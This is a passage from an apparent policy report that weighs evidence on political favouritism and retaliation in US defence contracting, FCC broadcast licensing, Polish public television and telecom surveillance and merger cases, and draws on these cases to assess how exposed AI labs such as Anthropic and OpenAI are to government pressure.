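| Independent commissions | 16% |
| Independent administrations | 18% |
| Bureaus within cabinet departments | 35% |
| Department-wide offices, such as a secretary's own | 48% |

Elections mattered too, but only where appointees had the most influence. In the department-wide offices, the chance rose from 44 to 49 per cent when the supplier was in a battleground state around a presidential election. In the independent commissions, the chance was slightly lower in battleground states.

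The researchers then looked at what happened when Barack Obama replaced Bush in 2009. If each party has its own favoured companies, a new president should bring in new suppliers. In cabinet departments, the chance that a contract went to a company that had won one the previous year fell from 27 per cent before the election to 24.3 per cent in Obama's second year. In independent agencies, it fell only from 34 to 33.3 per cent. The drop in the departments was about two percentage points larger, a difference that is statistically significant only at the loosest level the researchers used.

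The effect is small and may not apply to weapons, because the researchers matched contracts across agencies to compare similar purchases, and this removed long-term defence contracts. They also didn't check whether the new suppliers had Democratic ties.

The lack of competition could also be innocent, because experienced officials may already know which company is best. Among the contracts studied, however, cost overruns were 3 to 3.5 percentage points higher on non-competitive ones. That makes the innocent explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that party politics was the reason.

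AI contracts fall on the riskier side of these comparisons. Anthropic negotiated with a political appointee, an under secretary of war, and its 2025 agreement used a procedure for prototypes that falls outside the usual law on competition for contracts. Agencies can also lawfully skip competition for national security or because of a shortage of suppliers, and both reasons are easy to claim for a frontier model.

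### Donors and friends of the president

Fazekas and his co-authors combined seven warning signs of favouritism into one index and compared it with political donations from 2004 to 2015. An increase in a company's donations from $10,000 to $5 million was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the index. The researchers call the average effect modest. Donations to the president's party accounted for most of the effect, which was considerably larger in the agencies least protected from politics.

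The donations in the data came from companies' employees. Contractors themselves are banned from donating to federal campaigns, and a federal judge upheld that ban in a case reported by the watchdog POGO. If personal gifts affect how officials treat a company, OpenAI's distinction between its own money and its president's may protect it less than it hopes. The Brockmans' $25 million for MAGA Inc. was five times the upper figure in that comparison.

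Executives also reveal a party preference more often than their companies do. *CEO's Political Contribution and Rewards* (2024) covers about 2,600 American companies from 2000 to 2022. Only 38 of the 916 companies that gave through a political action committee (4 per cent) supported a single party, compared with 37 per cent of the 3,187 chief executives who gave their own money. Companies received more contracts from a department when their chief executives had given more to the members of Congress who oversaw it, which suggests that personal donations can bring business even when the company gives to both parties.

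Personal ties can matter independently of party. Researchers studied large companies that had links to Trump before he ran for president, when nobody could have formed those links for political advantage. After his election in 2016, these companies won more government contracts and were less likely to face financial penalties from regulators, according to Melbourne Business School's *Firms linked to Trump have benefited since his election, research shows*. The companies' political leanings, donations and lobbying did not explain the gains. The researchers did not conclude whether the gains reflected cronyism, because the companies may have found it easier to exchange information with the new government.

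Military ties can also help defence contractors. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, which covers many countries, found that employing a buying country's former military personnel as managers raised the value of defence contracts by about 40 per cent. A lab could hire retired officers for their knowledge of military purchasing without siding with a political party, though other customers might still object.

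An analysis of thousands of firms and elections published by the Cato Institute found no evidence that campaign contributions paid off for companies, regardless of their size or how many connections they had. This doesn't directly contradict the contract studies, because the analysis concerns corporate returns. An extra federal contract may hardly affect the value of a company that sells mostly to private customers.

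In *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors and Defense Contractors' Excessive Profits*, Wang (2013) compared the return on assets of each of 96 of the largest listed defence contractors with that of a similar company outside the group. The contractors were more profitable, but the gap was smaller for those with former officials on their boards. Wang suggests that these directors discouraged profiteering that might have brought trouble with the government. Companies could still have used connections to win more work at lower margins, and Wang did not sort the companies by party.

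Contract totals can easily mislead, as the case of Trump's ballroom donors shows. *Ballroom Billions* (Golinger, O'Grady and Claypool, 2026) counted $50 billion in new and increased government contracts for corporate donors over six months. *Lockheed, Palantir and Amazon helped fund Trump's White House ballroom* (Gioino, 2026) reported that more than half of the named donors received some of this money. But Lockheed Martin alone received $29 billion in defence contracts in 2008, according to Wang's figures, so a group that includes it would receive huge sums under any president. Showing favouritism would require comparing the donors with similar companies that gave nothing.

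Similar caution applies to the 2025 contract cuts by Musk's cost-cutting team. NOTUS's *DOGE’s Multibillion-Dollar Contract Cuts Are Hitting Blue Districts Hardest* found that only about 12 per cent of the cancelled US-based contracts were for work in Republican districts. But about half of all cancellations came from closing the foreign aid agency, whose contracts were mainly in or around Washington, a Democratic area. The figures also cover only where companies worked, so they don't show whom the companies supported.

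Researchers can say more about motive when they have documents. Under George W. Bush, White House aides showed officials at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies, a slideshow that named vulnerable Republican districts. The political scientist Sanford Gordon compared the agency's spending in those districts with its spending in Republican districts the slides left out. The American Prospect reported that building contracts were an estimated 272 per cent larger for vendors in the named districts. This is strong evidence that officials used contracts to help their party, but they did so to help candidates in close races rather than to punish companies for their political ties.

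### The JEDI contract

In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It planned to choose a single supplier, and Amazon was the favourite. Trump had often attacked Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*. In July 2019 Trump said publicly that he had heard many complaints about the contract and would ask the Pentagon to look at it closely. The new defence secretary, Mark Esper, began a review, but later withdrew from the decision because his son worked for IBM, one of the original bidders. In October the department chose Microsoft.

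Amazon sued the next month, arguing that pressure from Trump had led officials to make a series of errors in Microsoft's favour. In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract because Amazon was likely to prove one of the errors, which concerned the data storage in part of Microsoft's bid. The ruling did not address Trump's influence.

In April 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the officials who evaluated the bids had followed the rules and had not come under pressure from their superiors in the department. But the White House invoked presidential privilege, and several witnesses did not answer questions about their contacts with it, so the inspector general could not establish how far the White House had been involved. The report also found that two officials had violated ethics rules, one by hiding job talks with Amazon and the other by owning Microsoft shares,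 but concluded that neither violation had affected the award.

The department reconsidered the bids and chose Microsoft again in September 2020. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of political interference, which meant only that the company could try to prove it. Amazon never had to, because in July, under President Biden, the department cancelled JEDI, saying that the contract no longer met its needs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a replacement in December 2022, and they compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total.

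The public record shows that Trump was hostile to Amazon and took an interest in the contract, but not that his hostility decided the award. The most damaging allegation came in a 2019 book by Guy Snodgrass, a former speechwriter for Esper's predecessor, James Mattis. Snodgrass wrote that Trump told Mattis in 2018 to shut Amazon out of the bidding, and that Mattis refused. Amazon did get to bid, which is consistent with that account but also with Trump never having given the order.

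The JEDI contract is only limited evidence that a change of party in the White House reverses which companies the government targets. Amazon did better under Biden than under Trump, and Microsoft lost an exclusive contract. But Microsoft kept a share of the replacement, and almost two years of litigation gave any administration a reason to start again. Amazon's experience with JEDI may have encouraged it to court Trump later, though many companies that had lost nothing did the same.

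### How AI labs differ from arms makers

Large arms makers often survive changes of government because the government has few alternatives. The Department of Defense reported in 2022 that mergers since the 1990s had reduced its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five. Some weapons have only one possible maker. Frontier labs are also few, but their models can do many of the same jobs, and the Pentagon quickly turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. A lab is therefore more exposed than the only maker of a fighter jet, though less so while its model can do something its rivals' models can't. That may be why the White House was talking to Anthropic about Mythos within weeks of the blacklisting.

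AI labs are also more exposed than weapons makers because they can be replaced faster. An air force that wants to drop its aircraft supplier still needs that company's parts and engineers for decades, and a new design takes years to build. Trump gave the agencies that relied on Claude up to six months to stop using it. Switching models takes time and money, because staff have to test the new model and rebuild the software around it, but an angry president can order the switch and see the result before the next election.

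Commercial income helps protect a lab if the worst the government can do is cancel a contract. Anthropic could give up its Pentagon agreement without risking its survival, which Lockheed Martin could not easily do because it depends on military orders. Most large American companies are closer to Anthropic, since only 74 of the companies in the study of chief executives' donations had federal contracts worth more than 5 per cent of their revenue.

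But the government can also threaten commercial income. By Anthropic's estimate, the full measures against it threatened at least twenty times as much revenue in 2026 as the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. Amazon faced no comparable threat over JEDI, because nobody told defence contractors to stop using its cloud. A lab is therefore less vulnerable than an arms maker to the ordinary loss of a contract but more vulnerable to a boycott, at least if courts allow one.

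An AI lab's continuing influence over its product is the difference that matters most for safety commitments. A missile works the same way after delivery whatever its manufacturer thinks of the president. Some modern weapons depend on their makers for software updates, but those updates don't usually contain the company's views on which orders to follow. A lab trains its model to refuse certain requests and replaces it with a new version every few months. Officials who believe the lab favours the other party may therefore distrust the model, even without evidence of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a similar worry about Claude without relying on party politics.

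AI labs are more exposed to this risk than arms makers, and studies of defence contracting offer little guidance on what would happen to them. The studies measure which companies get government money. They don't follow companies that insisted on limits to how the government could use their products, so they can't show whether such limits survive when a company's political allies lose power.

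## Evidence from broadcast licensing

Broadcasting provides some of the evidence that contract data can't. Politicians who threaten a station usually object to something it airs, and anyone can see whether the programme disappears. A controversial programme is like a lab's usage restriction in that the company can accept some loss to keep it or quietly drop it.

### How a licence creates leverage

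American radio and television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose members the president nominates. According to Justia's *Broadcast Licensing Procedures & Legal Requirements*, licences and renewals each last eight years. To renew its licence, a station must have served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase that Congress has never defined precisely. The FCC applies the same standard when a station changes hands, so a media company that owns stations can't merge without the FCC's approval. The law forbids the FCC to censor programmes, but courts have let it consider programming when it decides on licences.

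The FCC almost never takes a licence away, but it has milder options. In a notice to broadcasters, the FCC (2026) listed fines, renewals with conditions or for a shorter term, orders to apply for renewal early, and formal hearings.

An official's threat against a station's licence can work even if the station would almost certainly keep it. Suppose the licence is worth $200 million, and the owner thinks that keeping a controversial programme adds a 1 per cent risk of losing the licence. The expected loss is $2 million, before legal fees. If the programme earns $500,000, dropping it is the sensible business decision. The official then never has to issue an order, so there is nothing for a court to review.

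The FCC can do a lot of damage by delaying a sale, even without refusing it. In 2023 it sent the $8.6 billion sale of Tegna, a company that owns television stations, to an administrative judge. Tegna's shares fell by more than 22 per cent in early trading, according to Next TV's *Tegna Stock Plunges After FCC Sends Standard General Deal to Judge*, and the buyer later gave up. The FCC, then under a Democratic chair, had raised questions about cable prices and newsroom jobs, so this case is not evidence of partisanship.

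### Kennedy, Johnson and right-wing radio

In 1949 the FCC adopted what people later called the fairness doctrine. Stations had to cover controversial public issues and give a reasonable opportunity for opposing views. The FCC enforced this lightly at first. In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment*, Friendly (1975) recalls that viewers complained after almost every controversial television documentary and that the FCC rejected every complaint.

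By the early 1960s, conservative preachers and commentators were reaching large audiences through small independent radio stations. The best known, Carl McIntire, went from two stations in 1957 to more than 475 in 1964. *How JFK Censored Right-Wing Radio*, by the historian Paul Matzko for the Cato Institute, describes the government's response. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, asked the leaders of the car workers' union for ideas, and they proposed auditing the broadcasters' taxes and using the fairness doctrine against the stations. Kennedy's office then sent the tax authorities a list of 18 conservative groups and programmes, and several lost their tax exemptions.

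The administration tried out the fairness doctrine in 1963, while the Senate was considering a treaty to ban nuclear tests. At the president's request, supporters of the treaty founded a committee to campaign for it. Almost every time McIntire or another preacher, Billy James Hargis, attacked the treaty, the committee wrote to stations demanding time to reply. The FCC also ruled, in a case from Cullman, Alabama, that a station could not refuse to air the other side just because nobody would pay for it. Friendly points out that the Cullman station won, because the FCC accepted that it had covered both sides in other programmes. But other stations now had reason to fear that airing a paid conservative programme would oblige them to give opponents free airtime.

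In October 1963, a White House aide asked Wayne Phillips, a former reporter working in the housing administration, to see whether the Fairness Doctrine could help the president's other policies. Phillips then ran a similar campaign for Lyndon Johnson's election in 1964. He reported to the Democratic National Committee that the campaign had won 1,700 free broadcasts, but he thought its effect in "inhibiting the political activity" of right-wing programmes was more important. Bill Ruder, a former assistant secretary of commerce, later said the strategy was to use the doctrine to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters", in a passage quoted by the conservative site Townhall (2012).

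McIntire's programme fell from 398 stations in 1965 to 183 in 1967. The Democratic Party's campaign can't explain the whole decline, because it ended with the 1964 election. Other groups continued the pressure. Patheos' *When the National Council of Churches Went to War* reports that in 1966 the council organised letters threatening fairness complaints against hundreds of stations. Some stations may also have lost interest in conservative politics after Johnson's landslide. But the campaign's memos leave little doubt that its organisers wanted stations to drop programmes and thought they had succeeded.

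In 1969 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fairness doctrine in a case about a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, that had refused free reply time to Fred Cook, a journalist whom Hargis had attacked on air. *Talking Back* (1976), a review of Friendly's book, put the value of the time at $7.50. Phillips had earlier recruited Cook to write against conservative radio, but Friendly found that none of the thirteen judges who heard the case knew about its political origins.

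### Nixon and the Washington Post

Republicans used a different part of the licensing system, the renewal contest. In the early 1970s, television licences lasted three years, and a rival could apply for a station's licence when it came up for renewal. Congress abolished these contests in 1996.

The Washington Post Company owned two of Florida's roughly 30 television stations. Their licences came up for renewal in early 1973, while the *Post* was investigating the Watergate scandal. Rivals challenged the licences of these two stations and no others in the state. Talbot D'Alemberte, who helped to defend the licences, recalls in *A Rememberance of Courage* (2002) that the challengers had no broadcasting experience but had been heavily involved in Republican politics. White House tapes recorded President Richard Nixon predicting that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its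 renewals.

The company's shares fell from $38 to $16 or $17 in the months after the challenges. The American stock market also fell that year, so the challenges may not explain the whole drop. But investors had good reason to worry, because most of a station's value lies in its licence. A company that loses its licence can sell only the cameras and transmitters.

The FCC renewed both licences, even though its chairman, Dean Burch, had once chaired the Republican Party. The *Post* continued its Watergate reporting, and its stations spent more on local news. D'Alemberte gives much of the credit to the company's head, Katharine Graham, who refused to consider a compromise. He admired his client, but the outcome supports his account and also shows that an independent-minded regulator can protect a company from a hostile president.

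Such independence has not been typical. Drawing on seventeen years as head of the FCC's complaints division, Ray (1990) found in *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* that politics had influenced the agency's decisions under both parties.

### Paramount, Skydance and ABC

In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the FCC's Democratic chair dismissed complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations and a petition against a Fox station. Brendan Carr, whom Trump made chairman, revived the three complaints, which involved networks Trump often criticised, but not the Fox petition. The petition raised different legal questions, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the pattern is hard to explain without politics.

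The CBS complaint concerned the editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, which Trump had also sued CBS over. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval to merge with the film company Skydance, because the deal would transfer the licences of CBS's local stations. On 1 July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit. The FCC approved the merger on 24 July, voting two to one. Skydance had promised to have no diversity programmes, to offer a range of political viewpoints, and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS.

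The FCC would have struggled to order a newsroom to accept an ombudsman, given the ban on censorship. It could obtain one because the company volunteered it while waiting for merger approval. The FCC and Paramount both denied that the lawsuit was connected to the merger, and companies often settle cases they expect to win. But the promises about bias addressed Trump's longstanding complaint and had little to do with the usual reasons for reviewing a merger.

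ABC gave way even faster that September. Its late-night host, Jimmy Kimmel, had commented on how Trump's supporters were responding to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that companies could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC-affiliated stations, announced it would stop showing the programme, and ABC then suspended it. Nexstar was seeking the FCC's approval to buy Tegna for $6.2 billion, but said this had played no part in its decision. Kimmel returned within a week, after protests from viewers and some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz.

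The FCC went further in 2026. In March, Carr warned that broadcasters "will lose their licenses" if they did not serve the public interest. He was responding to Trump's complaints about coverage of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Yahoo Finance's *FCC's Carr threatens TV broadcast licenses over news coverage*. On 28 April, soon after Trump called for Kimmel to be fired over another joke, the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for license renewal, which they were not due to do until at least 2028.

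The FCC's official reason for reviewing ABC's licenses was that the network's parent company, Disney, might have discriminated in hiring through its diversity policies. Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reports that the FCC had not used this power for more than half a century, though the FCC's notice cites an order issued the day before to another company, Bridge News. The FCC was also investigating ABC's talk show *The View*, and in June its chair, Carr, said that all options remained open, according to Reuters' *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC licence review* (2026).

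This time ABC sued, in August, and on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee, blocked the early review. She found that the possible loss of a licence was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" and that ABC would probably win its claim of retaliation. The FCC called her decision "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" (Associated Press, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). Carr had argued that Disney was suing too soon, since the FCC had not decided anything about the licences (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*).

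AliKhan refused to ban "any actions, formal or informal" to coerce the network, because ABC had not specified what further threats it expected. The injunction therefore stops the early review, but not informal remarks like the one that preceded Kimmel's suspension in 2025. ABC would have to go back to court after each new threat.

### Polish public television

In Poland, both main parties have taken control of the broadcaster Telewizja Polska (TVP). The state owns TVP, so a new government can change its output by replacing its managers, without threatening its licence.

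Poland's right-wing Law and Justice party won the October 2015 election. Within three months it passed a law that ended the terms of TVP's managers and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. Jacek Kurski, a former party politician, became TVP's head. Law and Justice argued that public television had favoured the previous government and that its changes would restore balance. In 2016 it gave the power to appoint managers to a new National Media Council, whose members served six-year terms. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had wrongly excluded the broadcasting regulator from these appointments.

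TVP then became much more partisan. International observers of the 2023 election found that it openly promoted Law and Justice and was hostile to the opposition. The opposition won, and Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December. The coalition could not easily change the law because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto bills. Instead, the culture minister used the state's rights as TVP's owner to dismiss its managers, and its news channel went off air. After Duda vetoed funding for public media, the minister put TVP into liquidation, which let it keep operating under a government-appointed liquidator.

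The new government said it was ending propaganda and that the 2016 ruling had undermined the old managers' appointments. Law and Justice called the move an illegal takeover. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Warsaw group that had criticised the old TVP, also questioned whether the method was legal.

The two takeovers were not equivalent, because the government of 2023 had better evidence of bias than the government of 2015. But each government could present its takeover as a repair of what the other side had done. The National Media Council's six-year terms did not protect the managers it had appointed, because the new government bypassed the council. A private lab is less exposed to this kind of takeover, since no government owns it or can replace its directors by decree.

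### Who gave way

The American broadcasters that gave in either had little money or needed the FCC to approve a merger. A small radio station could not afford a lawyer for every demand, and could easily replace one preacher's programme with another's. Paramount and Nexstar were large enough to fight, but fighting would have delayed mergers worth billions. Graham had no merger before the FCC, and her family controlled the company's voting shares, so she could not easily be removed when the share price fell.

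ABC is the most useful case because it changed its behaviour while the president and FCC chairman stayed the same. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $15 million towards Trump's presidential library to settle a defamation suit. Nine months later it suspended Kimmel, and in 2026 it sued. It may have changed course because its earlier concessions had not ended the pressure on it, or because viewers' anger in 2025 had made giving way damaging too.

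Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, concluded from ABC's victory that the FCC is a "paper tiger" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). That may be true for Disney, ABC's owner, but stopping the review took almost seven months, and a smaller company might have changed its programmes in that time. ABC told the FCC that the case was a signal to every media company to "accommodate the Administration's view" of the news or face consequences (MediaPost, 2026, *ABC Blasts 'Extraordinary And Unprecedented' FCC License Probe*). ABC had an interest in arguing this, and nobody can count the programmes that other broadcasters decided not to make.

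Giving way also has a political price. Paramount's new owners pleased one government, and Democrats have since threatened to undo their next merger.

### Government access to AI models before release

Unlike broadcasters, AI labs have no licence to renew. The FCC justifies its power over broadcasters by citing the scarcity of radio frequencies, and says in its notice that newspapers and streaming services have no comparable duty to the public. AI models don't use up a scarce public resource either, so a court should be less willing to let officials judge them by a vague public-interest test.

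In 2026, however, labs began to need the government's goodwill before a release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before public release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly created no mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages and opened the first only to organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default".

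The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, similarly described the order in *What Should Be Done* (2026) as creating an involuntary system of approval in practice. Lee (2026) reached the same view in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* after the government held back GPT-5.6 as well.

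Just Security gives the main reason to doubt that the framework is a form of licensing. The president can't require permits without authority from Congress, the order invokes no such authority, and courts would quickly block an attempt to enforce a permit requirement. On this reading, a lab that ignored the framework would break no law, whereas broadcasting without a licence is an offence.

The legal argument is right about the order, but the government stopped Anthropic without it, using export controls, which Congress had already authorised. A lab that considers skipping the voluntary process now has to consider that the government might respond with a compulsory measure, much as a station owner who receives a friendly call from the FCC has to think about licence renewal. Nobody knows how the government would treat a lab that openly refused access, because no lab has publicly done so.

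A station that loses its broadcast licence loses nearly everything, whereas a lab whose new model is delayed can still sell its old ones. But a lab that releases a major model every four months would need clearance 24 times during a single eight-year licence, and each delay could let a competitor release first.

Secrecy makes partisan treatment harder to prove for AI labs than for broadcasters. The FCC issues public orders with stated reasons, and a commissioner from the other party can object to them. ABC could use this record to show that its treatment was unusual. A lab that waited 30 days under an unpublished framework might not know whether a rival had waited five, or why. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

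The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration which checks models before release can extract concessions from the labs, though it accepts that these may serve the public at first. In June the government used its leverage to ask for more caution. The danger would be officials offering a lab quick clearance in return for dropping a usage restriction, or a lab dropping one in the hope of quick clearance. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

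A similar concession by an AI lab would also be hard to detect. Viewers noticed within hours when Kimmel's programme went off the air. SB 53 requires a lab to publish changes to its safety framework, but not to disclose that its negotiators left a restriction out of a government contract while a new model was waiting for clearance.

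## Evidence from telecommunications

Telephone companies also make concessions to the government in private, but court cases and merger filings have revealed some of these concessions. Like AI labs, these companies sell to security agencies and hold private information about millions of people. They also need federal approval for many of their mergers.

### Qwest and the National Security Agency

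On 27 February 2001, five weeks after George W. Bush became president, Joseph Nacchio, chief executive of the Denver telephone company Qwest, visited the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for US intelligence. The Denver magazine 5280 reported that he went to discuss a $100 million project, but that another topic came up. The NSA made a request he believed was illegal, and he repeatedly refused it. Officials removed every description of the request from the court papers. According to The Spokesman-Review, Nacchio's lawyer said in 2006 that the NSA wanted Qwest to join a warrantless programme that gathered information about Americans' phone records. In July 2001 the NSA gave other companies a contract that Nacchio had expected Qwest to win.

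Nacchio sold $52 million of Qwest shares that year. Prosecutors charged him with insider trading, arguing that he knew the company was struggling to meet its financial targets. He answered that he had been optimistic because he knew of secret government contracts, and that the NSA had then withheld them in revenge for his refusal. In April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 of 42 counts. He received a six-year prison sentence.

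The jury never heard the claim about revenge. Judge Edward Nottingham refused to let Nacchio present evidence of it, according to a 2007 news report, *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration*. The blog Washington Merry-Go-Round (2013) explains that the judge saw too little connection between Qwest's refusal of the NSA's request and the lost contract. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* adds that Nacchio's lawyers kept him off the witness stand because they feared cross-examination. An insider-trading trial was a poor place to test the claim anyway, because the jurors had to decide what Nacchio knew when he sold his shares, not why the NSA had chosen another supplier.

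Papers the court unsealed after the trial did not settle the matter. Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that the government's account refuted Nacchio. Emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) pointed out that the government had written this account in February and that Nacchio's lawyers had since answered it. The blog found it unclear whether the refusal had cost Qwest the contract, but saw no dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest considered illegal. CBS News' sceptical commentary *Revenge Of The NSA?* noted that companies lose contracts for many reasons and that Nacchio was trying to stay out of prison.

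The evidence that Qwest refused is therefore much better than the evidence that the NSA retaliated. Public attacks helped Anthropic prove retaliation after its own refusal over surveillance. A company that refuses a secret request may have no such attacks to cite, and may be unable to show a jury the documents it does have.

Fear of retaliation can influence a company even when it has no proof of retaliation. Payne, a Qwest executive quoted in Washington Merry-Go-Round, recalled a feeling that the NSA also acted for other agencies, so frustrating it would frustrate them too. An executive who believes this will expect to lose far more than one contract by refusing.

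### Immunity for the carriers that complied

News reports in 2006 named AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth as companies that had given the NSA what Qwest had refused to provide, though Verizon and BellSouth denied it. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits over the carriers' alleged help with warrantless surveillance. In July 2008, while the suits were pending, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which gave the carriers retroactive immunity. Judges had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request describing the surveillance as lawful and authorised by the president. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suits against the carriers in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

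Complying therefore turned out safer than it had looked. A lab that expects Congress to grant it similar immunity has less reason to refuse a doubtful request from a security agency. But a company can't count on such protection. The immunity covered only help with surveillance that the president had authorised after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it would not have protected Qwest if Nacchio had agreed in February 2001.

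The immunity is also evidence against the idea that a party taking power will target the companies that helped the previous government. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in 2006 and could have let the lawsuits against the carriers continue, but Congress ended them. House Democrats voted 128 to 105 against the bill, but Barack Obama, soon to be the party's presidential nominee, supported it in the Senate, and his Justice Department later defended the immunity in court. The carriers had helped a security agency that both parties expected to need again, and they had not campaigned for Bush. If a lab works closely with the Pentagon under one president, the next may be similarly forgiving, provided the lab's help looks like national service rather than support for a party.

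### AT&T, Time Warner and CNN

In 2016 AT&T agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of the news channel CNN, for about $85 billion. Trump, who often attacked CNN, promised during his campaign to block the deal, and on 20 November 2017 his Justice Department sued to stop it. AT&T and Time Warner did not compete with each other, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that the department had not taken a challenge to a merger between non-competitors to trial in 40 years.

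AT&T called the lawsuit "selective enforcement" and argued that the department was using competition law against it because the president disliked CNN's journalism, according to CNN's *Judge blocks AT&T's request to see White House communications about Time Warner deal* (2018). The department had already listed its antitrust division's written communications with the White House about the merger, and the list apparently showed nothing improper. AT&T also asked for lists of the division's conversations with the White House and of written communications that had gone through the attorney general's office, because a president can also reach the division in those ways.

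Judge Richard Leon refused on 20 February 2018 to make the government disclose more. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018) explains that a company can compel such disclosure only if it first produces some evidence both that the government treated it differently from similar companies and that the government did so for an improper reason.

AT&T failed to show that the Justice Department had treated a comparable merger differently. Its only example was Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal in 2011, but the department had sued over that deal too, and had settled partly because the FCC would supervise the merged company. Leon doubted that mergers could be compared in this way at all, because each case depends on the industry, size and likely effects of the merger. He never examined the department's motive. The Reporters Committee warned that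 his decision would make it "exceedingly challenging, if not impossible" for news organisations to obtain such evidence.

AT&T still won the case. In June 2018, after a six-week trial, Leon ruled that the government had not proved that the merger would harm competition, and he allowed it without conditions. The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld his decision in February 2019. The government's loss doesn't prove that the lawsuit was political. It had argued that AT&T could make rival television services pay more for Time Warner's channels, and lawsuits brought in good faith can also fail. AT&T didn't need to prove a political motive to win, because the government had to prove that the merger would harm competition. But AT&T had to wait almost seven months after the government sued to complete the deal.

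A lab's chance of proving retaliation may therefore depend on which of their powers officials use. Anthropic won in California under a test that doesn't require a comparison with another company. A lab that claimed selective enforcement in an antitrust case would have to find a similar lab that the government had left alone, and there are only a few frontier labs.

AT&T and Time Warner had also structured their deal to avoid needing FCC approval, partly by selling a television station in Atlanta. At the FCC, the companies instead bear the burden of proving that their merger serves the public interest. In 2025 several telephone companies, including AT&T, were waiting for the FCC to approve their deals.

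### Diversity programmes dropped for approval

Many American companies had adopted "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) programmes, which aimed to hire, promote and buy from more women and members of minority groups. In his first week back in office, Trump ordered federal agencies to act against such programmes when they amounted to illegal discrimination. Carr, the FCC's chairman, began writing to companies the agency regulates.

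In a letter to Verizon dated 27 February 2025, Carr complained of an "apparent lack of progress" and quoted the company's website, which called DEI "a source of strategic business value". At the time, Verizon was waiting for permission to buy Frontier, another telephone and internet company, for $9.6 billion. Carr told Verizon to take up the matter with the FCC staff reviewing its pending deals. The Intercept (2025) reported that he was open about using the Frontier deal as leverage.

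Verizon replied on 15 May that it was ending its DEI policies. It would no longer have any jobs focused on DEI or set targets for buying from diverse suppliers. It also stopped using its annual bonus plan to reward managers for increasing the share of women and minorities in its workforce. The FCC approved the Frontier deal the next day. T-Mobile and AT&T sent similar letters, and the FCC approved their deals too.

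| Company | Deal | Letter to the FCC | Approval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | Lumos | 27 March 2025 | 28 March | 1 day |
| Verizon | Frontier | 15 May 2025 | 16 May | 1 day |
| T-Mobile | Metronet | 8 July 2025 | 9 July | 1 day |
| T-Mobile | UScellular | 8 July 2025 | 11 July | 3 days |
| AT&T | UScellular radio spectrum | 1 December 2025 | Same week | Days |

T-Mobile's March letter announced some changes and a wider review. In July, the company told the FCC that it was ending its DEI policies "not just in name, but in substance" (Fierce Network). Verizon had used almost the same words in May, and AT&T's letter repeated them (Fortune, 2025). The later companies had apparently learned what the FCC would accept. TV Technology's *FCC Approves AT&T's $1 Billion Acquisition of UScellular Spectrum* (2025) shows that the FCC welcomed AT&T's promises in nearly the language it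 had used for Verizon's. AT&T also had a $23 billion purchase of spectrum from EchoStar pending.

The short intervals alone don't prove an exchange, because companies often settle their last promises just before a regulator decides. The Metronet deal had also been waiting for a national security review, which ended only in June, according to the FCC's *Domestic Section 214 Application Granted for the Transfer of Control* (2025).

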